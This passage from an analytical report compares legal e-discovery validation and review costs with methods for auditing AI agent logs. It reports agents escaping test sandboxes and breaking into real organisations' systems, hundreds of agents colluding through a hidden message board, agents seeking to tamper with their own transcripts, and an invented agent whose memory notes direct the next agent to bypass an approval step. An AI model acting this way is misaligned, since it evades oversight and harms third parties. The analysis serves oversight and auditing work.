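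The sample is small but informative. Suppose reviewers marked 100 of every 1,000 training documents responsive and the other 900 not responsive. If the FTC found no mistakes in its sample of 300, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 900, or nine documents, were wrongly marked. If the 100 marked responsive were also marked correctly, the reviewers would have caught at least 100 of 109 responsive documents, or 92%. The sample would not show how well the software applied the reviewers' labels to the rest of the collection.

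The FTC's evidence of a problem was also just a set of numbers with a possible innocent explanation, and another judge might have dismissed it as speculation. One difference is that Uber had training documents to sample, whereas LinkedIn's tool had none. The FTC also had a specific theory about what had gone wrong, and testing it required looking at only 300 documents.

### The legal test

Read together, the orders apply the test in Rule 26, which requires a reasonable inquiry and effort proportionate to the case. The proportionality factors that Peck quoted in 2012 include the money at stake, the parties' resources, the importance of the issues, and how much the documents would help to resolve them. The lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal find the same test in Schulte. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) emphasises that a party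 challenging a review must show a specific deficiency, whatever technology was used.

The same level of recall can therefore be good enough in one case and not in another. Suppose the heater company could raise recall from 75% to 85% by spending another $100,000 on review. A judge might well require the extra review if the heaters had caused fatal fires, but probably not if the dispute was about $50,000 in refunds.

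No comparable scale exists for auditing AI agents. An auditor who borrows the legal test would have to decide how much harm a missed log could do, without a lawsuit to set an upper limit on the amount at stake.

Recall of 70% to 80% is customary among specialists, and parties sometimes write it into their agreements. Uber's protocol used 75%, the same figure that the lawyers in Blair and Maron's 1985 test had asked for and that Cormack and Grossman used to compare methods in 2014. Gilbert's order gave the range some judicial backing but warned against treating it as a pass mark. Judges have known from early on that recall in this range means missing many relevant documents. In a 2014 opinion that Grossman and Cormack quote, Judge Denise Cote wrote that both software and human review "fell well short" of finding everything the parties might want.

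Some parties use elusion instead, which can be a much weaker standard. In James v. Cerebras, the parties negotiated a protocol that Magistrate Judge Robert Illman entered on 7 July 2026. It requires sampling the documents that generative AI excludes and sets an expectation that elusion won't exceed 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). Redgrave's human reviewers had about that level of elusion with a recall of only 64%.

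### Who sees the results

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often parties disclose their validation results. Published orders are a poor guide because they come mostly from cases where the parties fought over disclosure or agreed to something unusual. In his Uber order, Hixson wrote that parties "sometimes" exchange training sets and validation information, but that these parties had not.

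Courts have disagreed for more than a decade about whether parties must share the documents used to train review software. In *Rio Tinto*, Judge Peck cited a 2012 decision that gave plaintiffs full access to them. He contrasted it with the 2013 decision in *Biomet*, where the judge found no authority to order access but urged the company to reconsider. He also cited *Bridgestone v. IBM*, where the judge expected full openness. The parties in that case later reported that some training documents listed as non-responsive were responsive.

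Peck did not think access to training documents was essential. The choice of these documents matters less with continuous active learning (CAL), and he thought requesting parties could instead protect themselves by looking at an estimate of recall at the end, checking for gaps in the production, and examining samples of the documents marked non-responsive. But after Schulte, a party that hasn't negotiated for validation figures may not be able to get them. Of Peck's three alternatives, only checking for gaps is always available, and it is the least reliable way to find documents the requesting party doesn't know about.

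Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes that parties should write disclosure into their agreement at the start. LinkedIn and its subscribers negotiated their agreement in 2023, and it did not address generative AI. The Cerebras parties did write disclosure into theirs, and will exchange much of what the subscribers failed to obtain from LinkedIn. Under the Cerebras agreement, a party that plans to cull documents by keyword and then review the rest with AI must say so and compare the number of hits with and without the second filter. The other side can sample what the filters exclude.

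Courts have also begun to address sampling from AI records. *Verifiable Sampling for AI Prompts and Outputs* (Twigger) describes an order of 10 August 2026 that set a statistical sampling protocol for producing private subscribers' prompts and the outputs they received. These records are closer to agent logs than corporate email is, though they record what people asked for as well as what the system did.

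### Are recall and precision enough for generative tools?

Some lawyers doubt that the rules for older TAR fit generative AI review. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* points out that in TAR a lawyer normally reads what the software prioritises and makes the decision, while a generative tool can replace that first reading. Minerva26 considers it an open question whether generative tools need separate rules, and contrasts Beeler's approach with the Cerebras protocol.

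That protocol covers things that recall and precision don't measure. The parties must identify each AI model and its version, disclose every prompt, and send the other side a marked-up copy within three business days whenever a prompt changes. They must also list the kinds of file that the AI doesn't analyse, such as images, spreadsheets or badly scanned pages, and explain how they will review those files. A recall figure for only the documents that the model could read would not show that it had skipped every spreadsheet. A figure from the first week of a review would also no longer apply if someone rewrote the prompt in the second.

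Defenders of the existing approach can reasonably reply that software has been making final decisions to exclude unread documents since the first TAR protocols, as ComplexDiscovery notes, and that a blind random sample measures how many relevant documents it missed, whether or not anyone understands how it works. The New York Law Journal article argues that what matters is whether the process around the tool is sound. *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* (Davies, Wenzel and Guruli, 2026) likewise calls Beeler's decision "welcome guidance". Holding generative AI to a higher standard than human reviewers would also conflict with Peck's principle from 2015.

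This reply addresses how many documents are missed, but not what kind. Suppose the heater company's prompt describes overheating as a fault that customers report. The model might find every complaint and exclude every internal test by the company's engineers. If complaints made up 80% of the relevant documents, recall would be 80%, which is within the customary range, but the most important evidence would be missing. This could happen with any method, which is why Peck asked in 2012 whether the missed documents were highly relevant, and why the Broiler Chicken order required parties to hand over the ones they found. But reading a written prompt is a quicker check than sampling. The engineers' tests might appear only a few times in a sample of 2,000 documents, while anyone who read the prompt could spot the omission in minutes.

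The main obstacle to getting an opponent's prompts is that they may reveal a lawyer's thinking about the case, which American law protects as "work product". eDiscovery Today expressed surprise that the Cerebras parties had agreed to share theirs. Uber raised a similar objection to producing its training documents, and Hixson rejected it. He reasoned that if marking a document non-responsive made it work product, then marking one responsive would too, and no party would ever have to produce anything. That argument applies more clearly to labelled documents than to written instructions, so a party that wants to see its opponent's prompts still has good reason to negotiate for them before the review begins.

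## How have agent logs been audited so far?

Judges have already had to decide how to search a very large collection of AI records. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. These were chats rather than agent logs, but the two sides still had to agree on a sample, and they argued about who would search it and what counted as relevant. In the summer of 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators searched agents' own logs, without a court setting the terms, after agents had broken into real organisations' systems.

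### Twenty million conversations

The publishers asked in May 2024 for ChatGPT logs related to their content. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) says that it compresses old conversations for storage, so only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. It would have had to decompress billions of conversations to find every chat that mentioned The New York Times, so the two sides agreed to search a sample.

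The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and later asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers eventually accepted. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. A sample of 2,400, the size lawyers customarily use for documents, would probably have contained no relevant conversations.

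OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over the matches, as a producing party normally does. It proposed using search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in the publishers' articles. The publishers wanted the whole sample, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with them in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. District Judge Sidney Stein then upheld her orders, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

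Wang considered all 20 million conversations relevant because those that reproduced articles mattered to the publishers' claims and the rest mattered to OpenAI's defences. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives fair use, the rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission, as an example of such a defence. The court could learn little about how ChatGPT is normally used from a count of copied articles unless it could compare them with the conversations where no copying happened.

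An auditor who wants to know how often agents misbehave also needs the harmless logs, because the flagged ones alone don't give a rate. With the whole sample, the publishers also don't have to rely on OpenAI's choice of search method. N-gram matching, for instance, would find word-for-word copying but could miss a close paraphrase.

The main argument against this approach is privacy. OpenAI objected that a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status is still private after the names are removed, and that more than 99.99% of the conversations had no specific connection to the case. Stein thought the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order were enough. A company's internal test logs should raise fewer concerns, but logs of agents working for customers could raise just as many.

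In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Companies change their agents often, and a sample taken after a change can't show how the system behaved before it.

### Anthropic's two scans

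On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic started checking its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but some of the test environments were connected by mistake.

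Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the day after the review began, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed the break-ins. The earliest of these logs was from April, and Anthropic acknowledged that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

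The scan relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents decide how to look through the material. In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

The fourth incident was apparently not among the 141,006 runs, so even a perfect elusion test on those runs would have missed it. Lawyers would call this a failure of collection. The incident came to light because someone outside the company was due to receive the records.

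Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs, and logs of subagents (agents that work for other agents). A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

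The first-stage filter suited Anthropic's question, because an agent that attacks a company over the internet will usually leave an address in its log. It would work badly for misconduct in general. The hypothetical refund agent, for example, used a stolen key on its own company's systems and might never have produced a public address.

Under the Broiler Chicken protocol, Anthropic would have sampled both the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside and the flagged transcripts that Claude cleared. Anthropic mentions neither sample in its summary of the search. It does report that the search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that the process worked, but Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. Even if they were a random selection of all such incidents, a search with only 47% recall would have a 5% chance of finding all four.

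OpenAI has published a similar check on the system that monitors its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the system covered tens of millions of sessions in five months, raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. Comparing the system's flags with employee reports is a weak test of recall because employees report only what they notice, and a monitor could catch all of those cases while missing most of the ones nobody noticed.

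Anthropic's July scan also seems to have done better when runs are counted instead of incidents. It found three of the four incidents now known (75%) and six of the seven runs involved (86%). Neither figure is an estimate of recall, since both leave out any incidents or runs that remain undiscovered.

Anthropic also changed its mind about what the logs showed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Claude had acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. Lawyers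 also change their minds when they reread documents, but Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the most important logs in the collection.

Anthropic got part of the new evidence by restarting models from chosen points in the transcripts after editing what the models could see. When it gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer signs that the target was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but it usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Document reviewers have no equivalent method, because a lawyer can question the engineer who wrote an email but can't change one fact and observe what the engineer would have done.

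### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August 2026 studying the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used a shared software store to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

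OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and later about 200 more. It selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. To find out how much this search had missed, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the log of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI traced six after a closer search.

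OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some failed matches, the transcripts seemed to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Anyone who read only the retrieved material would have seen plenty of relevant records and little sign of how many were missing, like the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, whose searches averaged 20% recall.

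For METR's last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had chosen by a much simpler rule. It searched the logs of two models for the board's address followed by "zz", the letters with which the agents began their messages. Together with the earlier set, this gave about 1,300 transcripts. METR drew 100 new messages and had an AI analyst search for their authors:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
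| Traced to the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Traced to an agent, but not to the exact action | 6 |
| Not traced | 1 |

In some of the six cases, the agent's transcript ended before the message appeared. In others, a reset of the agent's container (the closed environment where it ran its commands) had erased that part of the record. METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of that activity. Based on the sample alone, the 95% intervals are about 95% to almost 100% for the first figure and 86% to 97% for the second.

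This completeness test avoids the main difficulty with an elusion test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR didn't have to read a sample of the logs it had not received. The board was a second record of the same events, so a message without a matching log showed that a log was missing. Litigants similarly compare an opponent's production with emails they already have.

But the test measures only the share of messages whose authors METR had found. An agent that posted 500 messages counts 500 times as much as one that posted once, and an agent that read the board without posting doesn't count at all. The agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the messages they exchanged through the software store, and METR thought this plausible but did not investigate it carefully.

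METR also checked part of what its search for messages had excluded. The board's storage area contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz". With help from an OpenAI researcher, METR examined the other 18.8 million, partly through a random sample, and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. This check is closer to a lawyer's elusion test than any other in these audits.

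Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so AI did most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, searched the whole collection twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to alert them. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. AI analysts then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from several searches.

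Some of the errors were caught. One AI analyst left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. Results also depended on the criteria used. One search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at about 50%. These examples show that the reading was unreliable, but nobody could calculate an error rate without a full set of correct answers to compare it with.

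The completeness test therefore let METR be fairly confident that it had nearly all the relevant logs, but did not measure how much its AI analysts had overlooked in them. A blind human reading of random passages, including ones the analysts had not flagged, would have helped to measure this. METR did read some random passages, but the messages and reasoning were often hard to interpret without a lot of context.

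OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with METR and Redwood, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, and says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the published account notes otherwise. OpenAI gave more access than is usual in litigation, where a party seldom invites the other side in to read its files. But METR had to persuade OpenAI to provide a fuller set of logs, whereas the FTC could ask a judge to make Uber hand over its 300 documents. METR acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions reflected a concern that companies might stop inviting investigators in.

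### A guide to log analysis

In April 2026, researchers from UK AISI, METR and several other organisations had already published a general procedure for work of this kind. Dubois and colleagues divide log analysis into seven steps and illustrate them with a cybersecurity test on which models had done surprisingly badly. Most of the steps have a close equivalent in document review:

| Step | In the example | Equivalent in document review |
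|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Find out whether the test results were valid | Establish what the case is about |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Build a database of 1,247 complete runs | Collect and cull |
| 3. Explore | Read low-scoring runs and try keywords | Read early samples and look for seed documents |
| 4. Refine the question | Ask whether the agents were refusing the task | Define "responsive" |
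| 5. Develop a scanner | Write a prompt describing four levels of refusal | Train the software or write the prompt |
| 6. Validate | Compare the scanner's labels with a researcher's | Use a control set, then sample the results |
| 7. Use the results | Count refusals for each model | Produce the documents |

In step 2, the team removed empty and incomplete runs. That makes sense for a study of refusals, but in a search for misconduct it could remove evidence. Anthropic's fourth incident ended when the model ran out of tokens, and some of the agents METR studied appear to have crashed their own runs while experimenting with ways to cheat. Dubois and colleagues note that how to handle incomplete logs depends on the goals of the analysis.

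Their advice on validation is close to good legal practice. They recommend testing a scanner on logs from every category it uses, including logs where it found nothing, to measure what it misses. Ideally, the people who label the test logs should not know the scanner's results. If identifying the behaviour is a matter of opinion, several people should label each log. They also recommend repeating the validation whenever researchers change the model behind the scanner.

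In the example, a single researcher labelled the test logs because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. The scanner distinguished refusals from non-refusals with an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. The scanner also chose the right one of the four levels 99% of the time.

This result is impressive, though the target was easy and some of the reported details are inconsistent. The team says it labelled a quarter of the 1,247 transcripts, which would be about 312, but reports using 400. It also names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4. Neither inconsistency shows that the scanner performed badly, but a lawyer who received a validation report like this would ask for the underlying labels.

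The team also used the same validation set both to refine the scanner and to measure its performance, two steps that lawyers try to keep separate. After reviewing the results, the team noticed that some models gave up by claiming that the task was impossible. It added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and tested the scanner on the same set again. The change probably improved the scanner, but only a fresh sample could have measured by how much.

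Researchers who choose test logs from every category can also misestimate a scanner's recall if they treat those logs as an ordinary random sample. Suppose a scanner flags 1,000 of 100,000 logs. A researcher reads 200 flagged logs, of which 190 are real cases, and 200 unflagged logs, of which two are. The scanner caught 190 of the 192 cases in this test set, for a recall of 99%. But each unflagged log in the test set represents 495 logs in the collection, while each flagged one represents only five. Across the whole collection, the scanner has therefore found about 950 cases and missed about 990, so its recall is about 49%. The Broiler Chicken protocol scales the results from each group up to the group's full size for this reason.

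Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size among the field's open questions. They chose to sample a quarter based on earlier work, but a quarter of Anthropic's wider collection would be 120 million transcripts. The sample sizes lawyers customarily use don't guarantee a useful estimate of recall either. But in legal discovery, a court order or an agreement between the parties can set the sample size before anyone has seen the results, and an opponent can object to it, whereas none of the guide's seven steps involves an opponent.

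### Memory stores

None of these audits examined an agent memory store, so the evidence so far is about logs. The closest thing to a memory store was the message board that METR studied, where agents left text outside their own logs for other agents to read later.

A single entry on the board could mislead a reviewer. Of the 1.2 million entries that began with "zz", only about 63,000 were individual messages. Most of the others were encoded fragments of about 6,000 files, each split into hundreds or thousands of entries. In a random sample of 100 entries, a reviewer would have found about five messages and couldn't have read most of the rest. Complete messages could also mislead. METR's investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage of some large project, and learned only on their last visit that it was part of an agent's name.

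A lawyer can usually judge an email by reading it, but a note in a memory store may be only a sentence long. Suppose the invented refund agent had saved three separate notes:

> The approval service is slow on Mondays.

> The deploy folder contains a working administrator key.

> When the queue is long, skip the slow service and use what is in the folder.

The first note is harmless, the second could be a security warning, and the third makes little sense by itself. A reviewer who judged each note separately might clear all three, although together they form an instruction for the next agent to bypass the approval step. If the reviewers in an elusion test also judged notes one by one, they would repeat the mistake and report that the search had missed nothing.

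The reviewer could instead read each store as a unit. Suppose a company has 10,000 stores of 200 notes each, 100 of the stores contain a set of three notes like these, and the reviewer has time to read 60,000 notes. If the reviewer read 300 complete stores chosen at random, there would be a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100. If the reviewer drew 60,000 notes at random from the whole collection, the sample would contain about nine notes from these sets, but the chance of it containing all three from even one store would be only about 0.3%.

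A language model or a tired person reading a whole store may overlook three notes among 200, and when several agents share a store, the relevant notes may be far apart. An auditor could instead group notes by the session they came from or the task they concern, if the system records these.

Notes also change. If the refund agent deleted its third note after acting on it, a search of the current store would find nothing wrong, however carefully the auditor sampled it. Emails and chats can disappear too. Wang (2025) records in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that OpenAI's deletion of some ChatGPT logs came up in the copyright case in January 2025. But deletion usually removes a whole email or chat, while an agent may routinely rewrite a note and leave a harmless version in its place.

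An audit of past behaviour therefore has to use each version of a note as its unit, together with when that version was current and which sessions read it. The logs can supply some of this if they record each time an agent opens or changes a file. The stored text can also fill gaps in the logs. One agent in METR's investigation lost part of its record in a reset, but its messages remained on the board, where it later found them and did not remember sending them.

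## What does a review of this size cost?

Lawyers adopted TAR largely to save money, so their bills show which parts of a large review cost less with software, but few of those bills are public.

### Before TAR

The usual source for review costs is still *Where the Money Goes* (2012), by the research organisation RAND. Eight very large companies shared confidential figures with RAND, which asked each to choose at least five cases and got usable data on 57 lawsuits and regulatory investigations. The companies described these cases as typical, but RAND warns that neither the companies nor the cases are a representative sample. None of the companies used predictive coding for review.

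Reviewing documents typically took 73% of the money, processing them 19% and collecting them 8%. Review took at least 70% of spending in more than half of the cases. CloudNine, a discovery vendor, gives RAND's figures as about $14,000 per gigabyte for review and $20,000 in total. Such averages are a poor guide to any particular case. GW Law's *Discovery Cost Projections*, an undated draft whose table for typical unit costs is blank, notes that studies' figures for the cost per gigabyte or per document differ by a factor of 10 to 100, though they agree fairly closely on review's share of the total.

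RAND calculated that spending on review would have to fall by about three-quarters to match spending on processing. It doubted that faster reading could cut it that much. The highest speed anyone claimed was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. In that time a trained speed reader can skim about 600 words and understand half of them. RAND therefore recommended predictive coding.

### An itemised bill

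The most detailed public figures come from a fee dispute in federal court in Kansas, *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (2020). Larry Lawson, the former chief executive of the aircraft parts maker Spirit, was suing over his retirement pay. Keyword searches had returned mostly irrelevant documents, and he insisted on TAR for the 322,524 documents found by the last search. Producing parties normally pay for their own searches, but Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell made Lawson pay for this one because its cost was out of proportion to the needs of the case. After reviewing Spirit's expenses line by line, she allowed $754,029.

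| Item | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First reading by contract lawyers | $172,344 | 23% |
| Training, supervising and supporting those lawyers | $43,085 | 6% |
| Project management | $62,572 | 8% |
| Processing, hosting and production | $171,999 | 23% |
| Law firms' fees | $304,030 | 40% |

Spirit's vendor used continuous active learning (CAL). Its contract lawyers read 76,802 documents, or 24% of the collection, at about 26 an hour and $2.24 per document. Reading the whole collection at that price would have cost about $724,000, so CAL cut the cost of the first reading by roughly the three-quarters that RAND had hoped for.

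The rest of the bill didn't shrink in the same way. Lawyers at two firms spent 650 hours on a second review, mostly confirming that documents were responsive and checking them for privilege and confidentiality. They also charged for supervising the review and arguing about it in court. The contract lawyers, their support and the law firms account for 69% of the total, close to RAND's 73% for review. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Spirit's bill includes court motions and leaves out collection.

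Spirit also underestimated the cost. In an earlier order in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas records that Spirit had predicted $290,000 to $460,000, plus costs it had not yet identified. Spirit had planned to stop at 65% recall but continued to 85% after Lawson objected. The review produced 9,128 responsive documents, at about $83 each. When Lawson asked the court to decide the case without a trial, only one of his 95 exhibits came from the review. That exhibit concerned when he began thinking about retirement, which was not the issue the search was about.

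Lawson also asked the court to make Spirit produce about 1,850 other documents that the contract lawyers had marked as potentially responsive. Sidley's *E-Discovery Update* (2021) reports that Spirit estimated the cost at $40,000, or about $22 per document, because its law firms would have had to review them first. Lawson refused to pay, and Mitchell denied the request. The software had already found these documents and the contract lawyers had read them, so nearly all the extra cost was for more senior lawyers to read them again.

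### Prices in 2026

Ahmadia and colleagues wrote in 2026 that public information on the cost of attorney review is limited, and named *Lawson* as one of the few cases to address it. Storage costs are easier to find, and range from about $168,000 to $430,000 in the three cases the paper lists. Three of the paper's five authors work for Relativity. No court or researcher appears to have published a price per document for 2025 or 2026, either for review by people or for review by generative AI.

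In the Redgrave test, the human team spent 1,123 hours on the 34,409 documents that the older tool selected, or about 31 documents an hour. At $58 an hour, the average cost of Spirit's contract lawyers, that reading would have cost roughly $1.90 per document, though wages have probably risen since 2020.

For the generative tool, one lawyer's 18 hours would cost $7,200 at $400 an hour, or 16 cents for each of the 45,004 documents. That excludes what Relativity charges to run the model. According to Relativity's documentation, a subscription includes an allowance of AI "units", and customers pay extra if they exceed it. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman the size of the allowance or the extra charges. They write that they have "no idea" what it would cost to run the tool on the full collection of 1.4 million documents from which Redgrave's came.

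The claim that generative AI review is cheaper rests mainly on the hours it saves. Those savings are large, but nobody outside the company can calculate what is left of them after paying for the software.

### A cost formula

The cost of a review depends on the size of the collection, the number of relevant documents in it, and how much assurance the team wants about what it missed. A simple formula keeps these apart:

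cost = S + a × N + b × k × R + c × V

- S is the fixed cost of setting up, such as writing a prompt or labelling a training set.
- N is the number of documents in the collection, and a is the cost of processing, storing and running software on each one.
- R is the number of relevant documents the search finds, k is how many documents people read for each one found, and b is the price of reading a document.
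- V is the number of documents an expert labels to validate the search, and c is the price of each label.

With CAL, most of the cost of human reading depends on R. Cormack and Grossman point out that adding mostly irrelevant documents to a collection would have little effect on that cost. With generative AI, the model reads everything, so the cost of running it grows with N. Writing the prompt is a fixed cost, as is training S-CAL, the version of CAL that learns from a sample. In all these methods, the cost of validation depends on V.

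Suppose a company has a million documents, of which 10,000 are relevant, and wants to find 8,000 of them. It validates the search with 3,000 labels, as in the Broiler Chicken order. Most of the prices come from *Lawson*. Processing and hosting cost about 53 cents per document, and a first reading cost $2.24. Spirit's contract lawyers read about eight documents for every responsive one produced, so k is 8. Lawson's expert had argued for a cheaper method in which people label 12,000 documents once to train the software. Spirit's vendor replied that Spirit's outside lawyers would have to do the labelling, and that at 50 documents an hour and $400 an hour this would cost $96,000, or $8 for each expert label. The price of running the language model on one document is unknown and appears in the table as g.

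| | People read everything | CAL | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | | | $7,200 |
| Processing and hosting | $530,000 | $530,000 | $530,000 |
| Running the language model | | | 1,000,000 × g |
| First reading | $2,240,000 | $143,000 | |
| Validation | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Total | $2,794,000 | $697,000 | $561,000 + 1,000,000 × g |

Generative AI is cheaper than CAL here if the model costs less than about 14 cents per document. If ten times as many documents were relevant, the reading CAL requires would cost $1.43 million, while the generative tool's costs would stay the same. If the collection were ten times larger but still had 10,000 relevant documents, the model would have to cost less than 1.4 cents per document to be cheaper.

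S-CAL might be cheaper than either. In Redgrave's data it needed 2,000 labels from contract lawyers, which would cost about $4,500 at Spirit's prices. Cormack and Grossman, who designed it, report that it trains and runs in eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of converting the documents into a usable form. The total for the example would be about $558,000.

The generative AI and S-CAL figures are for reviews in which the software's label is final. Having lawyers check all 8,000 relevant documents before handing them over would add about $173,000, at the $22 per document that Spirit estimated. That is more than the cost of the whole first reading under CAL.

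Validation looks cheap in the table because 3,000 labels are enough when a search has found thousands of relevant documents. The bribery search described earlier selected only 1,000 documents. Reading them would cost about $2,240, but showing that the search had at least 90% recall would take about 37,600 expert labels, or $301,000. Software has sharply reduced the reading needed to find relevant documents, but an expert must still read just as many to show how few are missing.

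Even $8 per label is probably too low, because it assumes that an expert reviews 50 documents an hour, which Spirit's vendor called an aggressive pace. At the contract lawyers' rate of 26 an hour, an expert's label would cost about $15. Organising a sample also costs money. Before the TAR review began, Spirit spent about $139,000 on three rounds of sampling to test search terms, although two of the samples contained only about 400 documents each.

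### The cost of reading agent logs

METR estimates that its investigation with Redwood at OpenAI used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for the use of AI models. That is about $308 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. This figure overstates the cost of reading a transcript, because the credits also paid for analysing the agents' messages and for experiments, but it leaves out the three investigators' time.

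A transcript therefore cost about 137 times as much as a document in *Lawson*. But many transcripts were millions of tokens long, while an email may have a few hundred. Cost per token is a fairer comparison, but METR's account does not give the average transcript length, and OpenAI redacted some figures on the scale of the data. Suppose the average was two million tokens.

If Spirit's contract lawyers had skimmed without a pause at a speed reader's 1,000 words a minute, each hour of reading would have covered 60,000 words, or roughly 80,000 tokens, for $58. Real reviewers are slower, so their reading would have cost at least that much per token.

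| | Contract lawyers in *Lawson* | AI analysis at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Per document or transcript | $2.24 | About $308 |
| Per million tokens | At least $725 | About $154 |

The AI analysis was cheaper per token as long as the average transcript had at least about 425,000 tokens. It included twelve searches of the whole collection, so a single search cost at most about $26 per transcript, or $13 per million tokens. Contract lawyers would have taken about 32,500 hours and cost $1.9 million to skim the same 1,300 transcripts once, and few of them would have understood the hacking techniques.

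For agent logs, then, N in the formula should count tokens instead of documents. One log may be a short exchange and another may run for days, so an auditor who budgets by the number of logs could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

Reading everything closely is still too expensive for the largest collections. At $26 per transcript, one search of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned would cost more than $12 billion. Anthropic's transcripts were probably much shorter on average, but the figure helps explain why it began with a simple filter and gave Claude only the 2% that the filter flagged. In the formula, a is then very low for most of the collection and much higher for the part that the model reads. As with any culling, the filter may discard relevant transcripts.

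Computing adds to the cost. METR accepted free computing credits, as is its standard policy. An outside auditor without such credits would have needed $400,000 to do the same work.

The price of an expert's label rises most. A lawyer can judge an email in a minute or two, but even a speed reader would need 25 hours to skim a transcript of two million tokens. At $400 an hour, that is $10,000 per transcript. Validating a search with 3,000 such labels would cost $30 million, compared with $24,000 for documents.

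An expert could instead read an AI's summary and the passages the AI picked out. If that took an hour per transcript, the 3,000 labels would cost $1.2 million, but the expert would tend to miss whatever the AI had missed. Experts could avoid this by reading random passages in full, but they would also have to read enough of the surrounding log to understand each passage, so each label would probably still cost much more than $8.

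## Does sampling still work when the thing sought is very rare?

In the eight review tasks that Cormack and Grossman compared in 2014, between 0.25% and 3.92% of the documents were relevant. Even at 0.25%, a random sample of 2,400 documents would contain about six relevant ones. Anthropic's wider scan covered about 481 million transcripts, seven of which came from the four known incidents. A random sample would need about 69 million transcripts to contain, on average, one of those seven.

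At that rarity, elusion tells an auditor almost nothing. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of how to check language models' answers, gives an identity that in lawyers' terms reads:

elusion = prevalence × (1 − recall) / (1 − share selected)

With prevalence this low, a scanner that flagged nothing at all would easily meet the 3% ceiling on elusion in the Cerebras protocol.

### The calculation for the 2026 scan

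The first stage of Anthropic's scan set aside about 471.8 million transcripts. Suppose an auditor wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than ten of them record a serious incident. If the auditor finds none in a random sample, the rule of three gives the sample size:

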